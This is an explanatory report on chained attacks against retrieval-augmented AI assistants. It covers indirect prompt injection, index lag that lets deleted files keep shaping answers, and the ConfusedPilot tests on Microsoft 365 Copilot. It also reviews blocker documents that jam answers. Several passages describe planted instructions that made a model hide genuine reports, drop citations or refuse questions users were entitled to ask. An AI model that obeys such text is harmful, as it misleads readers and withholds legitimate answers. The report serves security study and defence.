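# Chained vulnerabilities in AI retrieval systems: denied answers, deleted content that resurfaces, and escalation

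## How a retrieval system answers, and how one document can interfere

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. Companies use it to answer questions about their own files, and search engines use it to summarise web pages. When the files change, the answers change without anyone retraining the model. An attacker who can place a file where the system looks can therefore affect the answers other people read.

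One planted file usually does limited harm by itself, but it can do more when combined with a second weakness, such as a content filter that refuses too readily, a search index that lags behind deletions, or an assistant that can send data out. Such combinations can make a system refuse questions it could otherwise answer, or bring back deleted content. They can also lead to escalation, in which the attack spreads or lasts beyond the first affected answer, or gives the attacker further data or permissions.

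### From question to answer

When a shop employee asks her company's assistant how large a refund she may give for a damaged parcel, the system has already done most of the work. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work* describes this preparation for Amazon's cloud service. The system converts the company's documents to text and splits the text into passages called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system writes the vectors to an index, the searchable copy that it will consult instead of the originals, and records which file each chunk came from.

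When the employee types her question, an embedding model turns that into a vector as well, and the system looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a chunk *c* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The score approaches 1 as the directions of the two vectors get closer. The system adds the *k* highest-scoring chunks to the prompt alongside the question, where *k* is a small number set by the operator. Even a chunk ranked just below these has no influence on the answer.

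Because a retrieval system matches text by meaning, an attacker does not need to guess the exact words of a question. In Microsoft's example, a user of its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is looking for an e-mail in which a colleague praised a supplier, and the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "excited".

The model then writes an answer from the combined prompt, and commercial systems often check that answer before the user sees it. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a security study of Copilot, describes a compliance check at this point, and Microsoft describes a post-processing step there. If the check errs towards caution, it will also hold back some good answers.

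### Where copies of a document live

By this stage the refund policy exists in several places. The index itself holds a readable copy, because AWS has its customers create a field for the vectors, another for the text of the chunks, and others for details of the source files. Caches, backups and saved answers hold more copies, and different people can write to each.

| Copy | What it holds | Who can write to it |
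|---|---|---|
| Original | The whole document | Its owner and anyone with editing rights; for a web page, its publisher |
| Index | Chunks of text, vectors, details of the source | The indexing program and administrators directly; every author of a source file indirectly |
| Cache | Text that the system keeps at hand for speed | The system |
| Backup | An earlier state of the files or the index | Backup software and administrators |
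| Saved answers | Generated text, often with material from the sources | The system, in a chat history; any user who pastes an answer into a new file |

The indirect route into the index matters most for security. According to Microsoft, deleting an entry from an index in Azure AI Search, its search service for developers, requires an administrator's key or a role with that permission. An ordinary contributor needs neither to add an entry. When he saves a file in a folder that the system searches, the indexing program adds its text to the index. Saved answers can enter the index in a similar way. Microsoft keeps each Copilot prompt and response in the user's chat history until the user deletes it, but a user who pastes the response into a shared report creates a new source document for the next round of indexing.

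These copies do not change at the same time. Index lag is the time between a change to a document or its permissions and the matching change in the index. For Copilot, Microsoft says it indexes new files daily on SharePoint sites (its document-sharing service) that two or more people can open, and immediately indexes changes to files already in the index. Customers of Amazon's service must start a synchronisation themselves each time they add, change or remove a file, according to AWS's *Modify a data source for your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*.

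Deleting a source file may not remove its content from the index. Microsoft explains that a populated index in Azure AI Search exists independently of the files that fed it. Some set-ups therefore require soft deletion first, which marks a record as deleted but keeps its data in storage so that the indexing program can find the mark and remove the entry. If somebody erases the source before that happens, the index keeps what Microsoft calls an orphan document, which someone has to remove by hand. AWS offers a "Retain" setting that keeps the vectors after a customer deletes the data source. Stale content is content that still affects answers after its owner has deleted it, edited it out or closed it to the person asking. The vendors describe all of this in their manuals as ordinary operation, and it can happen without an attacker.

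### Text that acts as an instruction

Until 2023, researchers mostly assumed that anyone attacking a language model would be typing to it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described a different attack, called indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts text in a document that the system later fetches, and the model treats that text as an instruction, though the attacker has no authority to give one. This requires no direct access to the victim's system.

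An attacker can plant the text passively, by putting it on a web page and raising the page in search results, or by slipping it into a code repository or a collection of company files. He can also send it actively, for example in an e-mail to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail. When Greshake and colleagues tested the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, text hidden from human readers on a web page still affected the model. They also proposed a staged injection, in which a short text directs the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The harms they list include data theft, fraud, malware, manipulated summaries and loss of availability, where a prompt can make the assistant useless to the person it serves.

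The team demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications it had built around GPT-4. These demonstrations show that the attack was possible on systems of early 2023, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds, especially on current models.

The weakness comes from the way a RAG system builds its prompt. The operator's rules, the employee's question and the retrieved chunks all go into one stretch of text, which the model continues one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent that with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the input so that the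 database can never interpret the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can label retrieved passages as data, or train a model to give the operator's instructions priority. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but doubts that any of them will close the gap completely. His argument is based on how the models work, and experiments are needed to measure how often a particular defence fails.

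### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that someone tricks into using them for a person who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in the compiler's home directory, which also held the billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

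Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's having permissions from two sources. It had the customer's permission to write the debugging output and Tymshare's to write the statistics, but no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file under that scheme, the customer would have had to supply a token for the file, and he had none.

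A RAG assistant is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. Microsoft states that Copilot can open only what the signed-in user can open. Suppose a temporary worker writes a file, and a director later asks a question that retrieves it. The assistant processes the worker's text with the director's permissions. If the text contains an instruction and the model follows it, the worker has used access that nobody gave him. The compiler could have been rewritten to specify which authority it was using, but in a prompt the director's request and the worker's text are both just text, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

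The security firm Quarkslab instead looks for the fault in the tools around the model. It built a mock medical assistant with a tool that would fetch any patient's record by number. A line in the operator's prompt restricted the model to the logged-in patient's record. This stopped a direct request for another patient's record, but an instruction hidden in a web page got past it. Quarkslab then made the tool check the requested record against the logged-in user, and the attempt failed even after Quarkslab restored the weaker prompt.

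Quarkslab's test was a single demonstration with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The fix does not depend on the model, but it does depend on who is logged in. The attacker in the test was the user, so the tool could catch the mismatch. If a stranger's document manipulates the assistant during the session of a doctor who is entitled to the record, the tool's permission check passes. Permission checks limit the assistant to what the user may access, but it can still be tricked into misusing that access.

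### Three security properties

Security specialists sort harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can obtain it. Integrity means that information stays correct and that only people with the right to change it do so. Availability means that people can use a system when they need it.

A denied answer is a loss of availability. Deleted content that resurfaces is harder to classify. It compromises confidentiality if it reaches a reader who has no right to it, and integrity if it is false or out of date and the reader relies on it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues list it under confidentiality in their summary of attacks, but one of their two cases concerns a false report that its author had already deleted, which is also a failure of integrity. Escalation can damage confidentiality, integrity, or availability. An attacker may go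 on from one answer to private files, spread a false figure into other documents, or extend a refusal from one topic to many.

### What makes a chain

MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines a chain as a sequence of separate weaknesses in which one can directly create the conditions for the next. In its example, a number grows too large for its storage, so the program reserves too little memory and data overflows it.

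For attacks on retrieval systems the same idea takes the following form. Each link *i* has a precondition *P*ᵢ, which must hold before the step can work, and a result *R*ᵢ, which holds afterwards. The links form a chain when *R*ᵢ supplies something in *P*ᵢ₊₁ that the attacker did not already have. The shop's refund policy can serve as an illustration:

1. A courier firm may upload delivery notes to a folder that the assistant searches. It uploads a file with a false refund limit and an instruction to disregard other sources, and the file enters the index.
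2. Because the file is in the index, the employee's question retrieves it. The model follows the instruction, and the answer gives the false limit.
3. Because the answer looks reliable, she pastes it into the staff handbook, which the assistant also searches.

The courier firm was not allowed to edit the handbook, but its figure now appears there under an employee's name. A manager can stop the sequence by removing the uploaded file before anyone asks about refunds, but removing it after the third step leaves the error in the handbook.

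An attacker with access to one folder can also mount several independent attacks. Suppose the courier firm uploads one file that gives a false refund limit and another that makes the assistant refuse questions about late deliveries. Both attacks require permission to upload, but neither depends on the other's result. If someone stops the refusals and the false limit remains, the attacks share only an entry point. Closing the folder to outsiders would stop both, while a better filter might stop only the refusals.

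MITRE uses another term, composite, for weaknesses that must all be present at once. An assistant that reads mail from strangers, can open private files and can send messages out has three such weaknesses, none of which causes another. An attack that exploits them in order is still a chain, even though the weaknesses form a composite. By MITRE's definition, removing any part of a composite eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. Chains can be harder to break, because some of them branch and a defender who cuts one branch may leave another intact.

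### What a planted document cannot do alone

A file with an injected instruction has no effect until the system indexes it, which does not happen automatically even inside a company. Microsoft explains that when a Copilot user shares a file through a link open to all colleagues, the file enters only the individual indexes of people who follow the link, not the company-wide index.

The system must then retrieve the file. This happens only if someone asks a question close to the file's subject and the planted chunk ranks in the top *k*, competing with every genuine document on that subject. A file about refunds will normally not affect the answer to a question about holidays.

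After that, the model has to follow the instruction. RoyChowdhury and colleagues first tried a false sales report that contained no instruction, and Copilot presented it next to the genuine one, with links to both. The genuine report would have given a reader reason to doubt the false one. If no genuine document covers the subject, a false one may be believed even without an instruction.

Even when the model follows an attacker's instruction, the assistant's own access limits the harm. David C puts the upper limit at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. If the assistant can only show text to the person who asked, the attacker can cause a false or missing answer, or put a persuasive request in front of the reader. To steal data, the attacker also needs an exit, a route for data to leave the system to a place he can read. Without an exit, a planted document can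 mislead the director about her own files but cannot send them to anyone else.

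## A test on a commercial assistant: five attacks and their combination

In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues used planted documents to try five attacks on Copilot for Microsoft 365, then the name of Microsoft's workplace assistant. All five researchers worked at the University of Texas at Austin, and one, Mohit Tiwari, also ran a security company, Symmetry Systems. Microsoft has since changed Copilot, so the results show how it behaved then. They are still useful because the team attacked a live commercial service with its safeguards running and timed how quickly most of the effects appeared or faded.

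### The insider and the sales report

The attacker in the study is an employee whose colleagues trust Copilot's answers. She can only save a file on the company drive and share it. She cannot type into a colleague's Copilot window, tamper with the model's training, break into the operating system or exploit the hardware. The team also excluded privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains permissions her account does not have.

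Their invented company sells fleece jackets in a region called Whoville. Alice, the regional sales manager, writes the genuine fourth-quarter report, which shows revenue of $50.5 million across three districts, with growth in each. She recommends expanding into a fourth. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about the figures when he plans the company's strategy. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, has no say in the strategy and wants the company to pull out of Whoville. In her rival report, she lists revenue of only $10.5 million, changes each rise to a fall of the same percentage, and announces that sales in Whoville will end.

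The team kept the company's files in SharePoint. They used a script that could create 500 folders of 1,000 files each to fill the drive with text from HotpotQA, a public collection for testing question-answering systems. For the timed runs, they added between 100 and 500 harmless documents on the topic under attack.

Eve's report failed when it contained only false figures, because Copilot showed Bob both versions. The printed reply attributes Alice's dollar amounts to Eve's file, alongside Eve's claim that sales were down, and the study does not discuss this mismatch. The replies printed for the later attacks contain the same mixture. Either Copilot blended the two reports or the team made a mistake when writing up its examples. If Copilot blended them, Alice's report still influenced answers from which Eve had supposedly removed it.

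### Instructions that change the answer

In the next version of her file, Eve added a sentence claiming that the file took precedence over every other document. When Bob repeated his question, Copilot reported falling sales and a plan to close, named Eve's file as its only source and left out Alice's report. The sentence worked at the start, in the middle or at the end of the file.

Eve's attack worked without any rights over Bob's other documents. The team says the system still retrieved Alice's report and placed it in the prompt beside Eve's, but the model left it out when writing the answer. The team contrasts this with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack in which a language model writes false text for particular questions. Eve used a fixed sentence, which the team says affected any question on the subject.

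Copilot's answer still included a link to Eve's file, so Bob could have checked who wrote it. For the attack on citations, Eve added a request that Copilot not name the file, for privacy reasons. Copilot then gave the false account without a link. The team argues that a reader may think such an answer comes from Copilot's general knowledge and trust it more. It also acknowledges that Bob could reject every answer without a source, but Copilot would then be useless to him whenever it uses Eve's text. A wrong source may mislead him more than a missing one. The software developer Simon Willison describes a separate demonstration in which Copilot showed an attacker's content with an incorrect reference to a source document.

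In the third attack, Eve labelled her report confidential, and Copilot refused to answer Bob's question, citing security policy. It also withheld Alice's report, which Bob was entitled to read. Eve's report was a blocker document, one that makes a system refuse or fail to answer a question it could otherwise answer. The team wrote its labels by hand, but laboratory researchers have also produced blocker documents by optimisation.

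RoyChowdhury and colleagues explain the refusal in two ways. In their summary of the attacks, a content filter reacts to the label and keeps the document out of the answer, but in their description of the mechanism, the model reads the label and treats everything in the prompt as confidential. An administrator would respond differently to each explanation. She could adjust an over-sensitive filter, but a model that applies one file's label to other files in the prompt has the same fault that let Eve suppress Alice's report.

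The printed example does not show whether the label alone can cause a refusal, because its file also contained the sentence claiming precedence and the request to omit citations. One of those instructions could have excluded Alice's report while the label excluded Eve's, leaving Copilot with nothing to use. The timing results include refusals without prior suppression, so the label seems to have been enough by itself, but the study prints no reply from those runs.

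### Influence from deleted files

The last two attacks rely on index lag. The team found that Copilot's indexed copy of a document could remain briefly after the original was deleted. The compliance check on the finished answer did not catch this because it did not verify that the source still existed.

In the first of these attacks, Eve saves her false report, waits for Copilot to index it, and then deletes it. When Bob later asks about sales, he receives her version with a link to an error page. The printed answer names Alice as the author, so Bob has reason to believe it, and he can't use the dead link to trace the report to Eve.

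This example also doesn't explain why Copilot shows only Eve's version, since her file doesn't claim to take precedence. The same kind of file had failed earlier because Copilot displayed Alice's report beside it. The team may have left the sentence claiming precedence out of the printed file, or Alice's report may have been missing from the drive in that run. Without that information, the example shows that a deleted file could still affect an answer, but not that deletion helped it displace the genuine report.

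If Bob asks while Eve's file exists and she deletes it before he follows the link, he sees the same error page. The index lag matters only if he asks after the deletion, and Eve could also gain from it without having to time the deletion between his question and his click.

The other attack involves a real secret. An owner accidentally shares a confidential document with the wrong person and withdraws it before that person opens it. If Copilot has indexed the document in the meantime, that person may still be able to get its contents by asking a question. The study describes this case but doesn't print an exchange. Its measurements cover documents that the owner deleted or edited, but not revoking access to a document that stays in place, which is the more natural way to correct a sharing mistake.

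### How long the effects took

The team timed the attacks by repeatedly asking Copilot the same question and noting when the answer changed. With 500 harmless documents on the topic and five planted ones, suppression took 336 seconds, removing citations took 623, and causing a refusal took 672. When suppression was already working, removing citations took 87 seconds and causing a refusal took 104.

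The table gives suppression and refusal times in seconds. The last column is the suppression time plus the time for the refusal that follows.

| Harmless documents | Planted documents | Suppression | Refusal alone | Refusal after suppression | Both steps in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 74 | 284 | 57 | 131 |
| 100 | 10 | 84 | 374 | 62 | 146 |
| 300 | 3 | 202 | 562 | 74 | 276 |
| 300 | 30 | 267 | 614 | 83 | 350 |
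| 500 | 5 | 336 | 672 | 104 | 440 |
| 500 | 50 | 406 | 712 | 138 | 544 |

Adding harmless documents lengthened the wait, as did adding planted ones. An attacker who wanted quick results would therefore do better to plant five files than fifty. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute both effects to the extra material Copilot had to index and retrieve.

Indexing time does not easily explain the gap between the attacks. A file with a claim of precedence and a file with a confidentiality label should enter the index at about the same speed, yet the refusal took twice as long as the suppression. The way the delay was measured may be part of the reason. If Copilot follows a planted instruction only some of the time, a team that keeps asking until the answer changes will record a longer wait for the less reliable instruction. If the team asked every 30 seconds and the instruction worked one time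 in ten, the average wait would be about 300 seconds even if the index updated immediately. The study does not give the interval between questions, the number of runs or the spread of these results, so readers cannot tell how much of the delay came from a slow index and how much from an unreliable attack.

Restricting Eve's own access slowed her attacks but did not stop them. When she could open only 250 of the 500 harmless documents, suppression with five planted files took 587 seconds instead of 336, and a refusal after suppression took 205 seconds instead of 104. This is puzzling, since Bob was asking the questions and his access had not changed. The team does not explain the difference.

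The times after a deletion were shorter, and for these the team did give margins of error, of about 2 to 6 seconds. The team also compared deleting a whole file with removing only the relevant text, and compared Copilot's chat replies with new documents it wrote on request.

| Change to the file | Still affected chat replies for | Still affected new documents for |
|---|---|---|
| False report deleted | 42.4 s | Copilot could not create one |
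| False figures edited out | 74.4 s | 38.8 s |
| Harmless document deleted | 164.2 s | Copilot could not create one |
| Text edited out of a harmless document | 183.4 s | 143.2 s |

Deleting the file thus cleared its influence sooner than editing it did. It is unclear why a harmless document lasted almost four times as long as a malicious one, and the team does not say how many documents were on the drive for these runs. The figures cover only what Copilot would use in an answer, not whether the data remains in storage afterwards.

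### What the attacker gains by working in stages

An attacker who wants Copilot to refuse questions can plant the confidentiality label directly and wait 672 seconds. If she suppresses the genuine documents first and then adds the label, she waits 440 seconds (336 + 104), which is 232 seconds, or about a third, less. The staged attack was faster in all ten combinations of harmless and planted documents that the team timed, by 153 to 286 seconds. Removing citations was also faster in stages every time.

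Suppression made refusal faster but was not required for it, so the two steps are not strictly a chain. RoyChowdhury and colleagues observe the speed-up but do not isolate its cause, and at least three explanations fit.

First, suppression may have already removed the genuine documents from the answer, so the label had less competition. Second, Copilot may have finished indexing the harmless documents by the time the second step began. The team added those documents for the experiment, so the waiting times may include a backlog that would not exist in a company whose files had been indexed long before. An attacker there might gain much less from staging. Third, the team may have edited files that Copilot had already indexed for the second step, and Microsoft indexes edits sooner than new files. The team does not report whether it used new files or edited ones.

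The timing results would be more useful if they included a single file with both instructions, the arrangement in the printed refusal example. If such a file worked in about 336 seconds, staging would only waste the attacker's time. Either way, staging is risky for her, because Bob can receive a false answer between the two steps and become suspicious. A four-minute gain also matters little if she wants the refusals to last for weeks.

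### The chance that someone asks in time

How much harm a short window does depends on how often people ask. If relevant questions arrive at a rate λ and the deleted content stays usable for a time *w*, the expected number of questions that fall in the window is

*N* = λ × *w*

If a confidential document remains usable for 164 seconds after deletion and its subject draws two questions an hour, the expected number of questions in that window is *N* = 2 × 164 / 3,600, or about 0.09. If the questions arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the window is 1 − e^(−0.09), just under 9%. For a deleted false report, which remains usable for 42.4 seconds, the expected number at the same rate is about 0.02. An owner who corrects a mistake will therefore usually avoid exposure if it depends on chance.

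The estimate does not apply to an attacker who asks the question himself, because he needs to ask only once, at the right moment. If a colleague tells him that she has just sent him the wrong link and removed the file, he has more than two and a half minutes to ask Copilot what was in it. The calculation covers only the timing. He also has to know or guess that the document existed, and Copilot has to treat him as someone who is allowed to see it.

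A false report, by contrast, helps Eve only if Bob asks Copilot about it, since he is the one she wants to see the answer. She cannot control when he asks, but if she is patient she can leave the file in place until he does, so she has little need for the 42 seconds.

### When a false answer becomes a source

Eve can use a copy made by someone else. In the cascade RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe, her report, which claims precedence, enters the index, and Bob gets a false answer to his question. Bob saves that answer in a memo and shares it. Eve deletes her report. Copilot later indexes the memo, and another colleague who asks about Whoville may receive Eve's figures from Bob's memo.

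The false figures no longer depend on the index lag. If the memo stays on the drive for one eight-hour day, at two relevant questions an hour, 16 questions may retrieve it, compared with an average of 0.02 in the window after Eve's deletion. The memo will probably stay much longer than a day, since nobody has a reason to remove it. Cleaning up Eve's file or making the index respond instantly to deletions would not remove the memo. The saved copy is therefore a more serious problem than the short window, which was the novel part of the attack.

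*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, makes the general point that removing a document from an index leaves its influence behind in cached prompts and summaries. An old date on the memo may not help either. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated retrieved text can overturn answers that a model would otherwise have got right, and that changing the dates alone made little difference. Large models responded almost perfectly, however, to text that stated explicitly when the evidence stopped applying. Bob's memo would carry no such statement unless somebody discovered the error and wrote one.

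Copilot could not create a new document from a deleted file, so the false figures would reach the memo only if Bob has Copilot write it before Eve deletes her report, or if he copies the text out of the chat himself. If Eve instead edits the figures out of her report, Copilot can still write them into a new document for about 39 seconds afterward.

The memo would also normally contain Eve's figures but not her instruction. Copilot would then treat it like any other document, and the failed first attempt suggests that it would show both Eve's figures and Alice's. Bob's name may make the false figures more credible, but it does not stop Copilot from showing the true ones. The team adds that a request to omit citations could hide the link to the new document and make Eve untraceable. Once Eve's file is gone, this would work only if the memo contained the request, and the study does not show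 how it would get there. Separate laboratory experiments have tested instructions that copy themselves into a model's output.

The direct evidence for the cascade is slight. RoyChowdhury and colleagues state that two attacks can be combined in this way and give one example, in which they followed the suppression attack with the attack that uses a deleted false report. They print no exchange or timing for it, and do not say whether anyone saved an answer as a new document. The rest of the cascade is a plausible inference from Copilot's normal behaviour, since the product is designed for both saving answers and indexing files, but the study does not measure how often users save a false answer or how often Copilot repeats it.

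### The causes the team identified

RoyChowdhury and colleagues trace the attacks to three features of the system. Language models cannot internally enforce a separate security rule for each piece of data. The prompt mixes instructions with retrieved text, which made the suppression, citation and refusal attacks possible. Copilot updates its index at intervals to save time and computing power, so deleted files could still affect its answers.

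The team does not think a model should ignore every instruction in a retrieved file. An employee might ask Copilot to summarise last season's sales by following a company tutorial on writing summaries, which requires Copilot to follow the tutorial's instructions. A model that refused all retrieved instructions would block the tutorial's as well as Eve's.

They argue that updating the index in real time slows down answers and uses more computing power, so an operator may reasonably accept some lag for public or low-risk documents. Small systems can get the lag very low. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) describes a test system that checked for new records every two seconds and had them in its index after 0.9 seconds on average. It held only 43 documents, and the test covered additions, not deletions. While the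 retrieval system was under load, the older software on the same machine took about one and a half times as long to respond. The lag in a commercial product is therefore partly a trade-off against speed and computing power, though a test this small cannot show how large that trade-off would be for Microsoft.

Because the causes differ, fixing one leaves the others in place. An index that updated instantly would end the influence of deleted files but would let Eve's instructions take effect sooner. A model that ignored her instructions could still repeat text from a deleted file. The study recommends screening retrieved text with a tool such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, but warns that such tools miss some attacks and block some harmless text. It did not test Prompt Shields against the five attacks.

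### How much the results establish

The study shows that the attacks could work on Copilot in 2024, but it reports no success rates, so we cannot estimate how often they would work. It lists ten wordings the team tried (three for suppression, three for citations and four for refusal) but does not report how well each one worked. It also does not identify the language model Copilot was using.

Claims made about the work outside the study go further than its experiments. On their project page, RoyChowdhury and colleagues say they observed the problem in systems built on Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models, but the study reports results only for Copilot. Claude Mandy of Symmetry Systems, in a company article that the Cloud Security Alliance republished in November 2024, says the attack affects "all major RAG implementations". This is plausible for the planted instructions, because RAG systems share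 a design. But the timings depend on Copilot's own index, so they are not evidence about other systems.

The project page also differs from the study in attributing the problem mainly to improper access control and data security by the customer, rather than to the design of language models and of the index. Customers can reduce the risk by limiting who can add files, but Eve in the example had ordinary access to a shared folder, and many companies would consider her permissions correct.

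Symmetry Systems had a commercial interest in the customer's side of the problem. In October 2024, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Symmetry Systems enhances Data+AI Security Suite with ConfusedPilot protection* (2024), the company announced an expanded product to protect against the attacks its chief executive had helped discover. This does not discredit the measurements, but it is a reason to rely on the study's results over the broader statements in the company's publicity.

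Outside specialists mostly accepted the findings but disagreed about the remedy. David Sancho of the security firm Trend Micro told The Stack, a technology news site, that companies should use a closed set of documents to which internal users cannot freely add instructions, ideally one where every user is allowed to see everything the model can reveal. That would deal with both Eve and the confidential document, but companies would lose much of what they buy Copilot for. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot could have serious vulnerabilities after researchers reveal data leak issues*, Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys recommended that internal documents carry a record of their origin and approval before a retrieval system may use them. Such a record would also help with the cascade if it showed that Bob's memo came from an AI answer and that nobody had checked it.

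### Microsoft's response and its current documentation

The team presented the attacks in August 2024 at the AI Village of DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to Mandy, Microsoft then contacted the researchers. Montalbano reported in *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems*, for the trade publication Dark Reading, that Microsoft did not immediately respond to a request for comment. She also credits Microsoft with practical mitigation strategies, but Mandy, whose article she drew on, credits the researchers.

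Microsoft does not appear to have published a reply to the study, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the five attacks on a later version of Copilot. In an article on attempts to plant recommendations in the memory of AI assistants, Microsoft says that it keeps adding protections against prompt injection to Copilot and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours, but it does not name the five attacks.

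Documents could still carry instructions into Copilot after 2024. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a file that made Copilot store an instruction in its memory. Microsoft has since patched this weakness, which is listed as CVE-2026-24299 in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. That attack used a different method from Eve's report, so it does not show whether the report would work today.

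Microsoft gives a "daily" schedule for indexing new SharePoint files, but in the study, planted files affected answers within minutes. The published schedule may be a cautious upper limit, or Copilot may have found the files through Microsoft's ordinary search before the semantic index included them. Microsoft doesn't say how long the index takes to remove deleted files. In *Copilot Semantic Index Data Refresh*, a discussion on Microsoft's community site, a user asked how the index removes outdated information, and the answer quoted the same sentences about new and updated files.

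Outside controlled conditions, users have reported much longer delays than the study measured. Justin_Gaultier (2024), in *Sharepoint*, complained that deleted files still appeared in the search results of a site with more than 50,000 documents. A volunteer expert replied that rebuilding the index could take hours or days. The complaint was about SharePoint search, not Copilot.

The effect of revoking permissions is more uncertain. Microsoft limits Copilot to what the person asking may access, but does not say how soon a change in permissions takes effect. If Copilot checks current permissions for every question, someone who has lost access should get nothing from the text, even while it is still in the index. If Copilot relies on a stored copy of the permissions, that person may still get an answer until the copy is updated.

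According to Microsoft, when companies bring in material from other software through connectors, the index stores a copy of the list of people and groups who may see each item. A change to the list can take up to 24 hours to reach Copilot. The system updates these permissions only in a full crawl, which goes through the whole source again, and not in the quicker crawls that pick up recent changes.

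The position for ordinary SharePoint files is less clear. In September 2024, during an online question session announced by Sarah_Gilbert (2024) on Microsoft's community site, a customer asked whether Copilot would immediately reflect the removal of a permission. A Microsoft employee replied to the customer's question about which index Copilot agents use, but not to this one. Zeeshan (2025), in *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed*, reported that an agent was still answering from a site after he had blocked access. A member of Microsoft's external support staff told him that permission changes could take 24 to 48 hours to show. A support reply is weaker evidence than documentation or a test, and an incorrect setting could have caused the same symptom.

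If a 24-hour delay did occur, two relevant questions an hour would mean an expected 48 questions before the change took effect, compared with 0.09 for the deleted document in the study. Disclosure could then happen by accident, without an attacker who timed a question well.

Microsoft has been adding controls over what Copilot can find. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced a change to Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that keeps a site's files out of Copilot and company-wide search. Before the change, a file that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared could still appear for that user. In a revised notice, Microsoft (2026) moved the expected completion from late July to late September. Microsoft also plans an option to remove chosen files permanently, so that neither SharePoint search nor Copilot can find them. Its rollout is due to begin in early December 2026. Administrators will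 have to set up a policy to use it, and a policy aimed at Eve's report would not cover the same figures in Bob's memo.

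## Laboratory experiments on denying answers

RoyChowdhury and colleagues used a handwritten confidentiality label to make Copilot refuse a question, but they did not report how often the label worked. Other researchers have measured refusal rates on RAG systems they built themselves, where they could ask hundreds of questions with and without a planted document and count how many the system stopped answering.

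### Why an attacker would want a refusal

Unlike a false answer, a refusal gives the reader no claim to check against another source. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, add that refusals attract little attention because language models often decline ordinary questions, citing a lack of information or a safety risk. They give the examples of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries and an employee who wants to hide customers' complaints about him. The employee succeeds if his manager asks about complaints, gets no answer and moves on, even if she believes nothing false.

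A refusal caused by an attacker would hardly stand out in a system that already leaves many questions unanswered, though it would in a product that nearly always answers. Before planting anything, Shafran and colleagues found that their systems failed to answer between 7 and 51 of every 100 test questions, depending on the model and the document collection. Some commercial models were among those that failed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, did not answer where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question triggered a filter for sexually explicit content.

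### The two parts of a blocker document

The attacker in this study can add one document to the collection, edit it as often as she likes, query the system and read its answers. She cannot see the other documents and does not know which language model or embedding model the system uses. But she knows the exact wording of the question she wants to suppress, which the researchers consider realistic where staff fill in standard questionnaires or choose from a fixed list of questions.

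The attacker's blocker document has one part that gets it retrieved and another that causes the refusal. For the first part, the researchers simply repeated the question, since no text is closer in meaning to a question than the question itself. This put the blocker among the five retrieved documents (*k* = 5) more than 97% of the time. The systems never retrieved it for the other test questions. The damage is therefore narrow, and colleagues who ask about related subjects will notice nothing wrong.

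The second part is harder to make because the prompt also contains four genuine documents that often hold the answer. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways to produce the second part.

The simplest attack is an instruction to disregard the other documents and refuse to answer, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection. It takes almost no effort and reads like normal prose, but it fails if the model's developers have trained it to ignore instructions in retrieved text.

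Alternatively, the attacker can ask another language model to write a passage that would naturally lead to a refusal, such as one claiming that the facts are undisclosed. Most of these passages contain no instructions, so a defence that looks for injected instructions won't detect them.

The third way, the study's main technical contribution, is an automated search. A program starts with meaningless text and randomly replaces single tokens. It asks the system the question again with each variant and keeps the one that brings the reply closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. The final text looks like gibberish to a human reader. The researchers call the search "black-box" because it uses only the system's replies, not the model's internal workings.

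### How often the blockers worked

The researchers drew 100 questions from each of two public collections, Natural Questions (2.6 million Wikipedia documents) and MS MARCO (8.8 million web documents). They used two embedding models and six small open language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it, rightly or wrongly, without the blocker but not with it. They used GPT-4 Turbo to classify whether each reply was an answer, and its classifications matched human judgement in over 90% of the cases they inspected.

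| Way of making the second part | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Below 10% | 90% |
| Text written by another model | 1% | 53% |
| Automated search | 28% | 73% |

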